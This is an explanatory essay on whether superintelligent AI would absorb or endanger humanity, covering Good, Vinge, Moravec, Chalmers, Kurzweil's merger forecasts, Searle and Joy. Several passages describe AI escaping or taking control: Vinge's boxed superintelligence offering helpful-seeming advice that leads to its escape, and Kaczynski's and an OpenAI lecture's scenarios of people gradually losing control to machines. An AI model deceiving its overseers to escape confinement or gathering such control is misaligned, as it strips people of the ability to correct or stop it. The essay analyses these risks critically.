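# Will Superintelligent AI Absorb or Endanger Humanity? Kurzweil, Joy, Fukuyama and Bostrom

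## The question and the ideas behind it

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed the present human limits of lifespan, intellect and body. Since the late 1990s, its supporters and critics have disagreed about what will happen to humans once machines become far more intelligent than they are. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines. The computer scientist Bill Joy fears that humans will die out. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that they will lose the human nature on which equal rights depend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that people will be able to exceed their present limits, but he warns that a superintelligent machine could destroy them first.

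This disagreement is partly about forecasting which of these outcomes is likely, and partly about judging whether a person who merged with a machine would have survived.

### Terms

Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement holds that technology can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by ending ageing and greatly enhancing people's minds and bodies. The field studies the "ramifications, promises, and potential dangers" of the technologies that would do this. Being a transhumanist is therefore compatible with spending much of a career on what could go wrong, as Bostrom has.

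*The Transhumanist FAQ* defines a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that it is no longer clearly human by our standards. Bostrom counts three kinds of capacity: healthspan (the length of a healthy and vigorous life), cognition and emotion. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, he considers superhuman ability in any one of them enough, so a person of ordinary intellect who stayed healthy for centuries could qualify without help from AI. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that we may be as poorly equipped to imagine posthuman life as chimpanzees are to imagine ours.

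Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reserves the word for machines that surpass the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life. He dates it to 2045 and identifies it with the merger, in which human brains join with AI until the artificial part does most of a person's thinking. Chalmers uses the word more narrowly, for a chain reaction in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones.

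Uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer. Technicians might freeze the brain, slice it and record its connections layer by layer, which would destroy it. Tiny devices might instead learn to imitate the neurons and replace them one by one. A scan could also provide the information needed for uploading while leaving the brain intact.

### Good, Moravec and Vinge

The expectation that machines will overtake people is at least as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told his audience that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this remark in a timeline of such ideas. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that later writers repeat. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building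 such a machine early.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than humans can, and therefore one better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He concluded that it would be the last invention that people need ever make. Chalmers ends his quotation of Good there, but Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later argument about AI risk is about whether anyone can meet that condition.

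Chalmers restates the reasoning as three premises: there will be AI of human level; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and if so, there will soon be superintelligence. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others, such as a war or a decision not to proceed. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, which a critic may deny. Good does not specify how large each improvement would be. If successive machines gained 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the improvements would never stop, but no machine would be more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

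A separate argument concerns speed. Suppose that processors double in speed every two years and that human-level AIs take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes the AIs two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time speed would be infinite. Physics forbids the infinity, as Chalmers grants. He thinks the argument still has force, because human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

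In *After Life*, Hans Moravec (1989), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. He started from the retina, the best understood large piece of the human nervous system. It has about a million output fibres, each delivering about ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to reproduce one result, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Since the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected supercomputers to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty.

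Moravec stood apart because he looked forward to machines supplanting humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*). In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) calls intelligent machines "children of our minds", heirs we should want to outdo us.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was less optimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces that link people to computers so closely that the users become superhumanly intelligent,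 and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge did not think anyone could prevent this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also did not think that confining the machine would work. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the captors would feel like some 2,700 years to the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise advice that sounded helpful but led to escape. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI from scratch, but he ended up unsure, because enhanced people might form a sinister elite and would keep the deadly competitiveness that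 humans evolved.

Good's machine had not been built by the end of the twentieth century, and the period Vinge predicted ends in 2030. Chalmers thought in 2010 that hardware trends were a poor basis for forecasts, because the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

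### Four places for humans

If superintelligent machines do arrive, where does that leave people? Chalmers sees four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

A machine could cause human extinction without hating anyone. Chalmers imagines a powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he writes that humans could not expect to outlast it in the long run. Moravec compared the danger to the fate of South America's marsupials when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north.

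Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, describes an unusually detailed scheme for isolation. Ordinary humans stay on Earth and live in comfortable retirement on taxes they levy on robot industries. Anyone may become a machine, but must give up legal standing as a human being, the vote, the subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In exchange, they get a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space. Chalmers expects many people to find this kind of separation unattractive because it means turning their backs on progress elsewhere.

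Inferiority means sharing a world with the machines as lesser beings. Moravec pictured people spending their long lives "staring stupidly" at machines that describe their latest discoveries in baby-talk. The Futurist (1999), in a report on his 1999 book, said he also compared humans to animals in a nature preserve, or to pets. Chalmers doubts that the arrangement would work, because the machines would think so much faster than people.

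Integration is the outcome in which people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the upload. In *After Life*, Moravec describes this as an operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and places a sensor-filled hand on the brain. It scans the top few millimetres, writes a program that imitates the tissue there, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living cells almost perfectly. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and should feel no difference. The surgeon then makes the switch permanent, removes the idle cells and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. When the surgeon lifts its hand away, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient sees from a new body.

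More than one of the four outcomes can occur in the same future. In Moravec's 1993 scheme, the people who stay on Earth live in isolation, while those who leave become something like the machines. Faster beings in space may absorb anyone who leaves late, and it is hard to say whether that would be integration or extinction.

### Forecast and judgement

Suppose Anna and Ben have both read about Moravec's surgeon, and both are sure that almost everyone will have had the operation by 2080. Anna thinks the patients survive, because they never lose consciousness, they remember their childhoods, and they care about the same people as before. Ben thinks each patient dies during the operation and is replaced by a program with the same memories. Anna and Ben agree on every event between now and 2080, but Anna would call the result integration and Ben would call it extinction. Asking the patients would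 not help, because a faithful copy would insist it was the original even if it wasn't.

Chalmers calls Anna's position the optimistic view of uploading and Ben's the pessimistic view. He splits the issue into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He is hopeful that it would be conscious, because he thinks that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and that silicon could have the right organisation. Other philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious, in which case nobody could survive uploading as a conscious being. But even if Chalmers is right about consciousness, the upload might not be the same person. A twin identical to me down to the last molecule would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed me and spared the twin, I would still be dead.

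Vinge raised a problem that applies even to people who never copy themselves. He argued that a mind that stays the same size cannot live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It has to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with "the soul that it was originally" once it had grown enough. He was describing the best outcome he could think of, in which humans become their own successors.

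Survival can also mean that humanity as a whole survives. Moravec's "children of our minds" might carry on human culture after everyone now alive has died, much as ordinary children do. Someone could welcome them as heirs and still deny that any of us had survived.

### The four authors and their main texts

Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked on machines that read print and recognise speech. He predicts that people will extend their minds with AI until the artificial part dominates, and he regards the result as still human.

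Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. He argues that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and that researchers should give up some lines of work.

Fukuyama became famous for *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), a book about the triumph of liberal democracy. He argues that equal rights rest on a shared human nature and that technology that alters this nature puts those rights at risk. Early on, he criticized biotechnology more than AI.

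Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for almost two decades. He thinks posthuman life could be far better than ours, but that superintelligence is one of the most likely ways humanity could lose the chance to have it.

Joy and Fukuyama are thus critics of transhumanism, and transhumanists usually call opponents like Fukuyama bioconservatives. Kurzweil and Bostrom are on the other side, although on the danger of extinction Bostrom is often closer to Joy than to Kurzweil. These are their main texts:

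- 1999: Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
- 2000: Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the magazine *Wired*
- 2002: Fukuyama, *Our Posthuman Future*; Bostrom, "Existential Risks"
- 2003: Bostrom, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence"
- 2004: Fukuyama, "Transhumanism", in *Foreign Policy*
- 2005: Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*; Bostrom, "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity"; Kurzweil and Joy, "Recipe for Destruction", a joint article in *The New York Times*
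- 2008: Bostrom, "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up"
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2024: Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer*; Bostrom, *Deep Utopia*
- 2026: Bostrom, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence"

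## Kurzweil: humans will merge with their machines

Kurzweil forecasts that AI will reach human level by 2029, that people will connect their brains to it in the 2030s, and that this will make them millions of times more intelligent by 2045. He thinks the resulting beings will still be human and will still be us, though he raises some doubts about the second claim himself. He developed these views in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which all give the same date for human-level AI.

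### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolution of any kind speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. The first cells took billions of years to appear, but once DNA could record what had worked, the main animal body plans took only tens of millions. Technology continues the process, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Success also attracts money, which speeds up technological progress further.

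Every technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits, and another takes over. By Kurzweil's count, Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, is the fifth such technique in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

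His mathematical model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and computers help people add to that knowledge:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount that people spend on computing, which itself grows exponentially. The second equation becomes dW/dt = bNV, and now the growth rate rises exponentially too. He calls this double exponential growth. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

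calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

which gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000 and about 10 million billion for 2023.

The weak point is the equation for knowledge, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already have. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that with steady spending knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square root, then W rises only as the square of time, not explosively.

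Kurzweil's later figures fall short of his 2001 projection. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, with a doubling about every sixteen months. His 2001 curve gives an increase of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023. The doubling time was supposed to fall below a year, but it lengthened. Computing kept growing exponentially, but the growth rate did not keep rising.

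At the present pace, a twentyfold shortfall would delay his dates by only about six years. Kurzweil often answers critics this way. When the physicist Roger Penrose suggested that tiny tubules inside neurons perform quantum computations, Kurzweil replied that even if they made each neuron a thousand times more complex, computers would match the brain only about nine years later. This reply can answer any objection about the amount of computing required, but not the objection that something other than computing is missing.

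### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, claims that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If we count each decade at the rate it starts with, the total is

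10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10,230 years.

A rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800 years, so Kurzweil's figure is on the high side even if we accept his assumption. It also depends heavily on the distant future. *Escape velocity*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, gives 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100, so half of the total comes in the final decade.

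He adds that the 21st century will see about a thousand times as much progress as the 20th. This follows from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so each century would see 1,024 times as much progress as the one before.

Progress is harder to measure than the price of computing, because it would need a unit that covers antibiotics, aeroplanes and the internet. Kurzweil uses the time between major events. On his list of milestones in natural and human history, the gaps shrink steadily, down to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He then combines fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and finds the same acceleration. He thinks this shows that the trend doesn't depend on his choice of events.

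But all the compilers lived at about the same time, and people know the recent past in more detail than the distant past. A scholar who drew up such a list in 1500 would have written plenty about the printing press and the voyages of his own lifetime, and very little about the Bronze Age, so progress would have seemed to accelerate towards 1500. Adding lists by fourteen of his contemporaries wouldn't have removed the bias. A fair test would need a definition of a milestone that was fixed in advance and applied equally to every century, or else a measure of results such as output per worker. Kurzweil did point to American productivity growth, which rose from 1.6 per cent a year before 1994 to 2.4 per cent afterwards, as the beginning of an explosive phase, but growth fell back after about 2005.

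Two of his public disagreements can also be tested, because he put dates on his predictions. Around 2000, a Nobel laureate on a panel with him said that nobody would see self-replicating devices engineered at the molecular scale for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that the task needed a century of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 calendar years. He counted ten years at double the rate, ten at four times and five at eight times, which add up to a hundred. Those 25 years have passed, and nobody is known to have built such a device. In 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil predicted it would take five to ten years. No such drug had arrived by 2013, and the weight-loss drugs that have spread since then work mainly by reducing appetite.

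Still, the point behind these replies is sound. People who extend the present in a straight line will badly underestimate anything that is growing exponentially, though whether it is growing that way has to be established in each case. In 1990, according to Kurzweil, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and sceptics thought the rest would take a century or longer. If output doubles every year, the work takes a little over thirteen years, and the Human Genome Project did finish on time.

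### From human-level AI to the merger

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result, 20 million billion calculations per second, is 2,000 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023.

A fast computer also needs the right software. Kurzweil favoured scanning the brain in detail and copying its methods. He thought that by about 2030, nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, could scan the brain from inside its capillaries. He also described training large neural networks and letting them read. He wrote that computers would be able to read and model documents by the 2010s, and could then work through the world's books and magazines. This is much closer to how companies built the language models of the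 2020s. So he was roughly right about the pace of AI, although the method he favoured was not the one that succeeded.

Kurzweil thinks that machines will surpass human intelligence once they reach it. Machines can copy skills to one another, which people can't. Kurzweil and his colleagues spent years teaching one computer to recognise continuous speech, after which anyone could download the result in seconds. Machines also remember exactly and run on circuits millions of times faster than neurons. His milestone is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide many of its abilities to pass, since solving every mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't a person. He expects that by the time a machine passes, it will exceed the best humans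 in most fields.

In the merger Kurzweil expects next, billions of nanobots would enter the bloodstream, settle in the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with nearby neurons. They could make a neuron fire or keep it from firing, and could link neurons that have no biological connection by relaying signals to each other. Kurzweil prefers them to surgical implants, which sit in one place or a few, because nanobots would need no surgery, could work at billions of points at once and could leave on command. As early evidence, he cites researchers at the Max Planck Institute who built transistors that could sense and control a neuron's firing without touching it, and used them to steer a living leech from a computer.

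In the 2024 book, the nanobots mainly connect the brain to the cloud. The extra thinking takes place in distant data centres, where simulated neurons add new layers to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles our most abstract thought. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a person's mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when this begins in the 2030s, and millions of times by 2045. This growth fits his other figures, because at sixteen months per doubling, a thousandfold increase takes about thirteen years.

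But Kurzweil treats these multiples of computing power as multiples of intelligence without explaining how he would measure intelligence. A student with a phone can already use a data centre that performs far more calculations than her brain does. She can look up more than her grandmother could, but nobody would say she is thousands of times more intelligent. The gain in intelligence depends on how closely the brain and the machine work together, and we can't infer that from the amount of computing power available.

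Not everyone would have to merge with machines. Kurzweil writes that the new intelligences will seem like devoted servants to people who stay biological, and that looking after these people will occupy only a trivial part of the intelligences' minds. This is close to the outcome Chalmers calls inferiority, although Kurzweil expects it to be comfortable.

### The record so far

Kurzweil has put dates on enough of his forecasts to reveal a pattern. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an essay collection marking the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, reprints an essay he wrote at 53, in about 2001. In it he expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could in effect outrun old age. The table compares this forecast with those from his 2001 essay and his books.

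| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers read documents and model what they have read | 2001 | 2010s | Roughly right, a few years late |
| Glasses and contact lenses project virtual worlds onto the retina | 2001 | 2010 | Missed |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | about 2001 | about 2011 | Missed |
| Scientists understand in detail how every region of the brain works | 2005 | 2025 | Missed |
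| Small factories make almost any product, molecule by molecule | 2005 | 2020s | None exists |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Plausible |
| Nanobots work inside the human brain | 2001 | about 2030 | Nobody has them |

He has done best on software and worst on anything that has to be built at the molecular scale or work inside a body.

Kurzweil's 2029 date long looked eccentric. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence in about 2060. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the consensus was once between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it had moved to 2029, and later it briefly reached 2026, which Kurzweil remarks put him among those who expected slower progress. In July 2026 the site listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

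Other experts still give much later dates than Kurzweil. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

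Some of the gap comes from the different standards. Chatbots already pass for people in short conversations, and a machine could hold up through a long interview without being able to do every office job better than most professionals. Kurzweil has a bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test. He has a fair chance of winning, but a win would not show that he was right about 2045, because that prediction also depends on the nanobots.

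Kurzweil's schedule for connecting brains to machines is in trouble. In 2001 he expected brain nanobots by about 2030. In 2024 he expected simple brain–computer interfaces to affect daily life as much as smartphones within the coming decade, but today's implants require surgery and serve a small number of patients. Kurzweil answers that superhuman AI will help engineers build what they can't build now. AI may well speed up the design, but doctors would still have to wait ten years to learn what billions of foreign objects do to a living brain over that time.

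Kurzweil expects AI to surpass the best humans in most fields by 2029 and people to merge with it sometime in the 2030s. Even if both dates hold, the most capable minds on Earth would be machines that nobody had merged with for several years. If the nanobots take until 2060, that period would last three decades.

### The pattern and the copy

If the technology does arrive, Kurzweil thinks that a person could survive merging with it. He argues that our atoms come and go, so we can't be a particular collection of atoms. He compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water is gone in milliseconds, but the shape may last for years. In his view, a person is also a lasting pattern, and a machine might be able to carry it on. He exaggerates when he says that even neurons exchange all their molecules within weeks, since most neurons in the cortex keep their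 DNA for life, but his argument only requires that someone could survive a complete change of material.

If I am a pattern, however, then anything with my pattern should be me, and Kurzweil gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines that technicians scan him while he sleeps and build a duplicate, "Ray 2". In the morning they tell him the good news that he now exists in a more durable form, so they no longer need his old body and brain. Kurzweil writes that he "may beg to differ". Ray 2 remembers growing up in Queens and studying at MIT, but the original might never have learned that Ray 2 existed, and their lives diverge from the moment of the copy.

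Gradual replacement, the method of Moravec's robot surgeon, seems to avoid the problem. If surgeons replace Kurzweil's neurons with artificial ones a few at a time, his friends find the same man after every operation. There is only one Kurzweil throughout, and no one seems to die at any stage.

Kurzweil then notices that gradual replacement leaves an artificial brain with his pattern and no biological brain, just as if the technicians had built Ray 2 and destroyed the original. He concludes that this "also means the end of me". But his body already replaces its own material all the time, so he wonders whether he is constantly turning into somebody else, and he leaves the question open.

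The difficulty is that he finds each of these claims convincing, and they can't all be true:

- A copy with my pattern is not me.
- Replacing my brain gradually amounts to copying me and destroying the original.
- I survive the gradual replacement of my material in everyday life.

Someone who wants to survive the operation will probably reject the second claim, because two processes can have the same result and still differ in what happened to the original. If a town replaces the planks of a bridge one at a time while people go on crossing it, most of us would say that the old bridge is still there. We wouldn't say that if the town built an identical bridge next to it and blew up the first. But then it matters how gradual the replacement is. If I survive when it takes ten years, do I survive when it takes ten minutes, or a tenth of a second? It is hard to see why there should be a sharp line.

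One could also give the first claim less weight. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we should care about the continuity of our memories and character, which can matter even if the person who survives is not the same person. On that view, Ray loses less than he thinks when the technicians dispose of him.

Merging through nanobots raises a different worry, because it adds to the brain and needn't destroy any of it. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of views on AI, quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhanced themselves could end their lives without knowing it.

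Kurzweil's theory of identity makes this worry worse. He says a person's pattern persists because it changes only gradually, but the singularity is by definition a time of extremely rapid change. Suppose the artificial part of someone's mind starts with the same capacity as the biological part and doubles every year. After ten years, the biological part makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Children also grow into very different adults, but they do so over about twenty years and keep the same brain. The faster Kurzweil's forecast comes true, the harder it is to say that the old pattern has continued.

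### Searle's objection

All of this assumes that the artificial part would have experiences. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program could be enough to produce them. In 1980 he asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. The people outside believe that somebody in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand either, since it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

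Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their physical powers, as stomachs digest food, and that an artificial brain with the same powers would also be conscious. But simulating those powers would not be enough, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He used this argument against Kurzweil in a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. If he was right, a patient whose brain was gradually replaced with artificial parts might slowly lose consciousness while still talking normally to the doctors.

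Kurzweil replies to Searle's Chinese room argument in *The Singularity Is Near*. He argues that the man in the room is only one component of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that we should ask whether the whole system understands Chinese. He points out that he understands English, although none of his neurons does. He also thinks that imagining a man with a book misleads us about scale, because rules that could handle any question in Chinese would be vastly larger and more complicated than any book.

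Searle had already considered the first point. He imagined the man memorising the rules and doing all the work in his head, outdoors. The man is now the whole system, and he still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Defenders of the reply say that there might then be two minds in one head, one of which understands Chinese without the other knowing. This is hard to disprove, though it may sound absurd.

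Kurzweil also cites an experiment in which researchers in San Diego connected artificial neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters. He reports that the mixed network behaved the same way as a fully biological one, which supports his claim that artificial parts can do the work of neurons. Searle could accept this result without changing his mind, because he never denied that a machine could behave correctly.

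Kurzweil more or less concedes this. He holds that no objective test can show whether something is conscious, since scientists can measure only behaviour and brain activity, and that we only assume other people are conscious. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that machines can't be conscious, but it also means that he can't be certain they would be. People who accept the merger would be risking their lives on that assumption. If Searle is right, someone with billions of nanobots might remain conscious for as long as the old brain kept working, but the other 99.9 per cent of the thinking would not be conscious.

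Kurzweil predicts that people will come to accept machines' claims to be conscious, because the machines will be clever and moving enough to persuade us and will "get mad" if we refuse. He describes this as a political prediction, not a philosophical argument. The question of machine consciousness is already dividing the industry. In Fortune, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects that a large share of researchers will relatively soon regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness. Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman, whose praise appears on the cover of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, insists in Fortune that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way.

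### What Kurzweil means by "human"

Kurzweil also argues that we survive in a sense that doesn't depend on consciousness or on the fate of any particular person. He writes that future machines will be human even if they aren't biological, because they will derive from our civilisation and because what makes us human is our drive to extend ourselves beyond our limits. He still held this view in November 2026, when Fortune interviewed him and described him as an adviser to the brain-interface company Subsense. "It did not come from Mars," he said of AI. "We created that." He added that expanding how we think is the definition of humans.

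Under this definition, the machine heirs that Moravec hoped for would count as human. But being descended from humans isn't enough to make them human, just as we descend from fish but don't call ourselves fish. And if the drive to exceed our limits is what makes someone human, then a woman who is happy with her mind and turns down the nanobots is less human than machines that have that drive.

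## Joy: self-replicating technologies may end the human species

Bill Joy accepted most of Kurzweil's forecast, and it horrified him. In his April 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could make humans an endangered species. He used "robotics" to mean machines that would become more intelligent than people, as well as the bodies they might use.

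Joy's essay makes four separate arguments: people may come to depend on machines they no longer control, superior competitors may displace people, a small group may release something that copies itself, and people who move into machines may stop being human. Only the argument about self-replication would still hold if nobody ever built an intelligent machine.

Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that became a standard in universities. According to Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he had been promoting Sun's new networking software just two years earlier.

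### A conversation in a hotel bar

Joy dates his worry to a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting in the hotel bar with Searle when Kurzweil came over, and Searle and Kurzweil resumed a debate from earlier in the day. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but someone he respected was telling him they were close.

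Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described how people might surrender control to intelligent machines without ever deciding to. Readers learn only on the next page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured many others over 17 years. One of them badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target himself.

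Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. He began giving the book to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who had written the argument. When Joy's essay appeared, the Kaczynski quotation drew more attention than Joy's own argument. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, "or perhaps Sun's business rivals", had seized on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication.

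Joy describes a second source for the essay in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011). He says that utopianism was common at the time, and that people had written about dangerous technologies in the 1950s but discussion had since died down. He worked out how to tell the story again while helping with an Aspen Institute project on global poverty, then took it to the editor of *Wired*.

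### Drifting into dependence

Kaczynski starts by supposing that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people. Either the machines then make all the decisions, or some humans keep control.

He thinks people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions would turn out better. Society would meanwhile grow more complicated, until nobody was intelligent enough to make the decisions that kept it running. People would then depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. He doesn't claim that people would knowingly hand over power or that machines would seize it.

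In a hypothetical control room for an electricity grid, engineers overrule the software fifty times in the first year and are right about half the time. Ten years later they overrule it twice a year and are nearly always wrong, and after a bad blackout the company removes the override. Each of the company's decisions is sensible when it is made, but after another ten years nobody who works there has ever run the grid by hand.

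Dependence alone doesn't put machines in charge, though. A city would quickly become uninhabitable without its water supply, but the residents still control the supply because they can dismiss its managers and hire others who understand the pumps. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people can neither check the machines' decisions nor replace the machines. People might use a second machine to check the first, but if they can't follow its reasoning either, they would have to trust the second machine instead.

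If humans keep control of the machines instead, Kaczynski expects a small elite to hold it. Ordinary people might still run their own cars and computers, but the elite would run the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a more humane one might reduce the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind one might look after people, giving them hobbies and treating anyone who was unhappy. Kaczynski thinks these people might be happy but would not be free, and he compares them to domestic animals. Making machines obedient would not prevent these outcomes, because in this half of the argument the machines already obey their owners perfectly.

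People inside the industry now make the same argument. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* is adapted from a Harvard lecture, and the lecturer stresses that the views are personal. The lecturer describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than its human competitors, even when those humans use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". When every company faces the same incentive, people lose control of the economy, and perhaps later of politics.

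Competition strengthens the argument because it explains why people wouldn't stop when they noticed what was happening. The company that ran the grid could have kept its override and accepted a few more blackouts, but a company with rivals might go bankrupt if it did the same.

### Losing to better competitors

Joy took his second argument from Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors, and gave South America as an example. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined it to North America, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials. He thought this took only a few thousand years.

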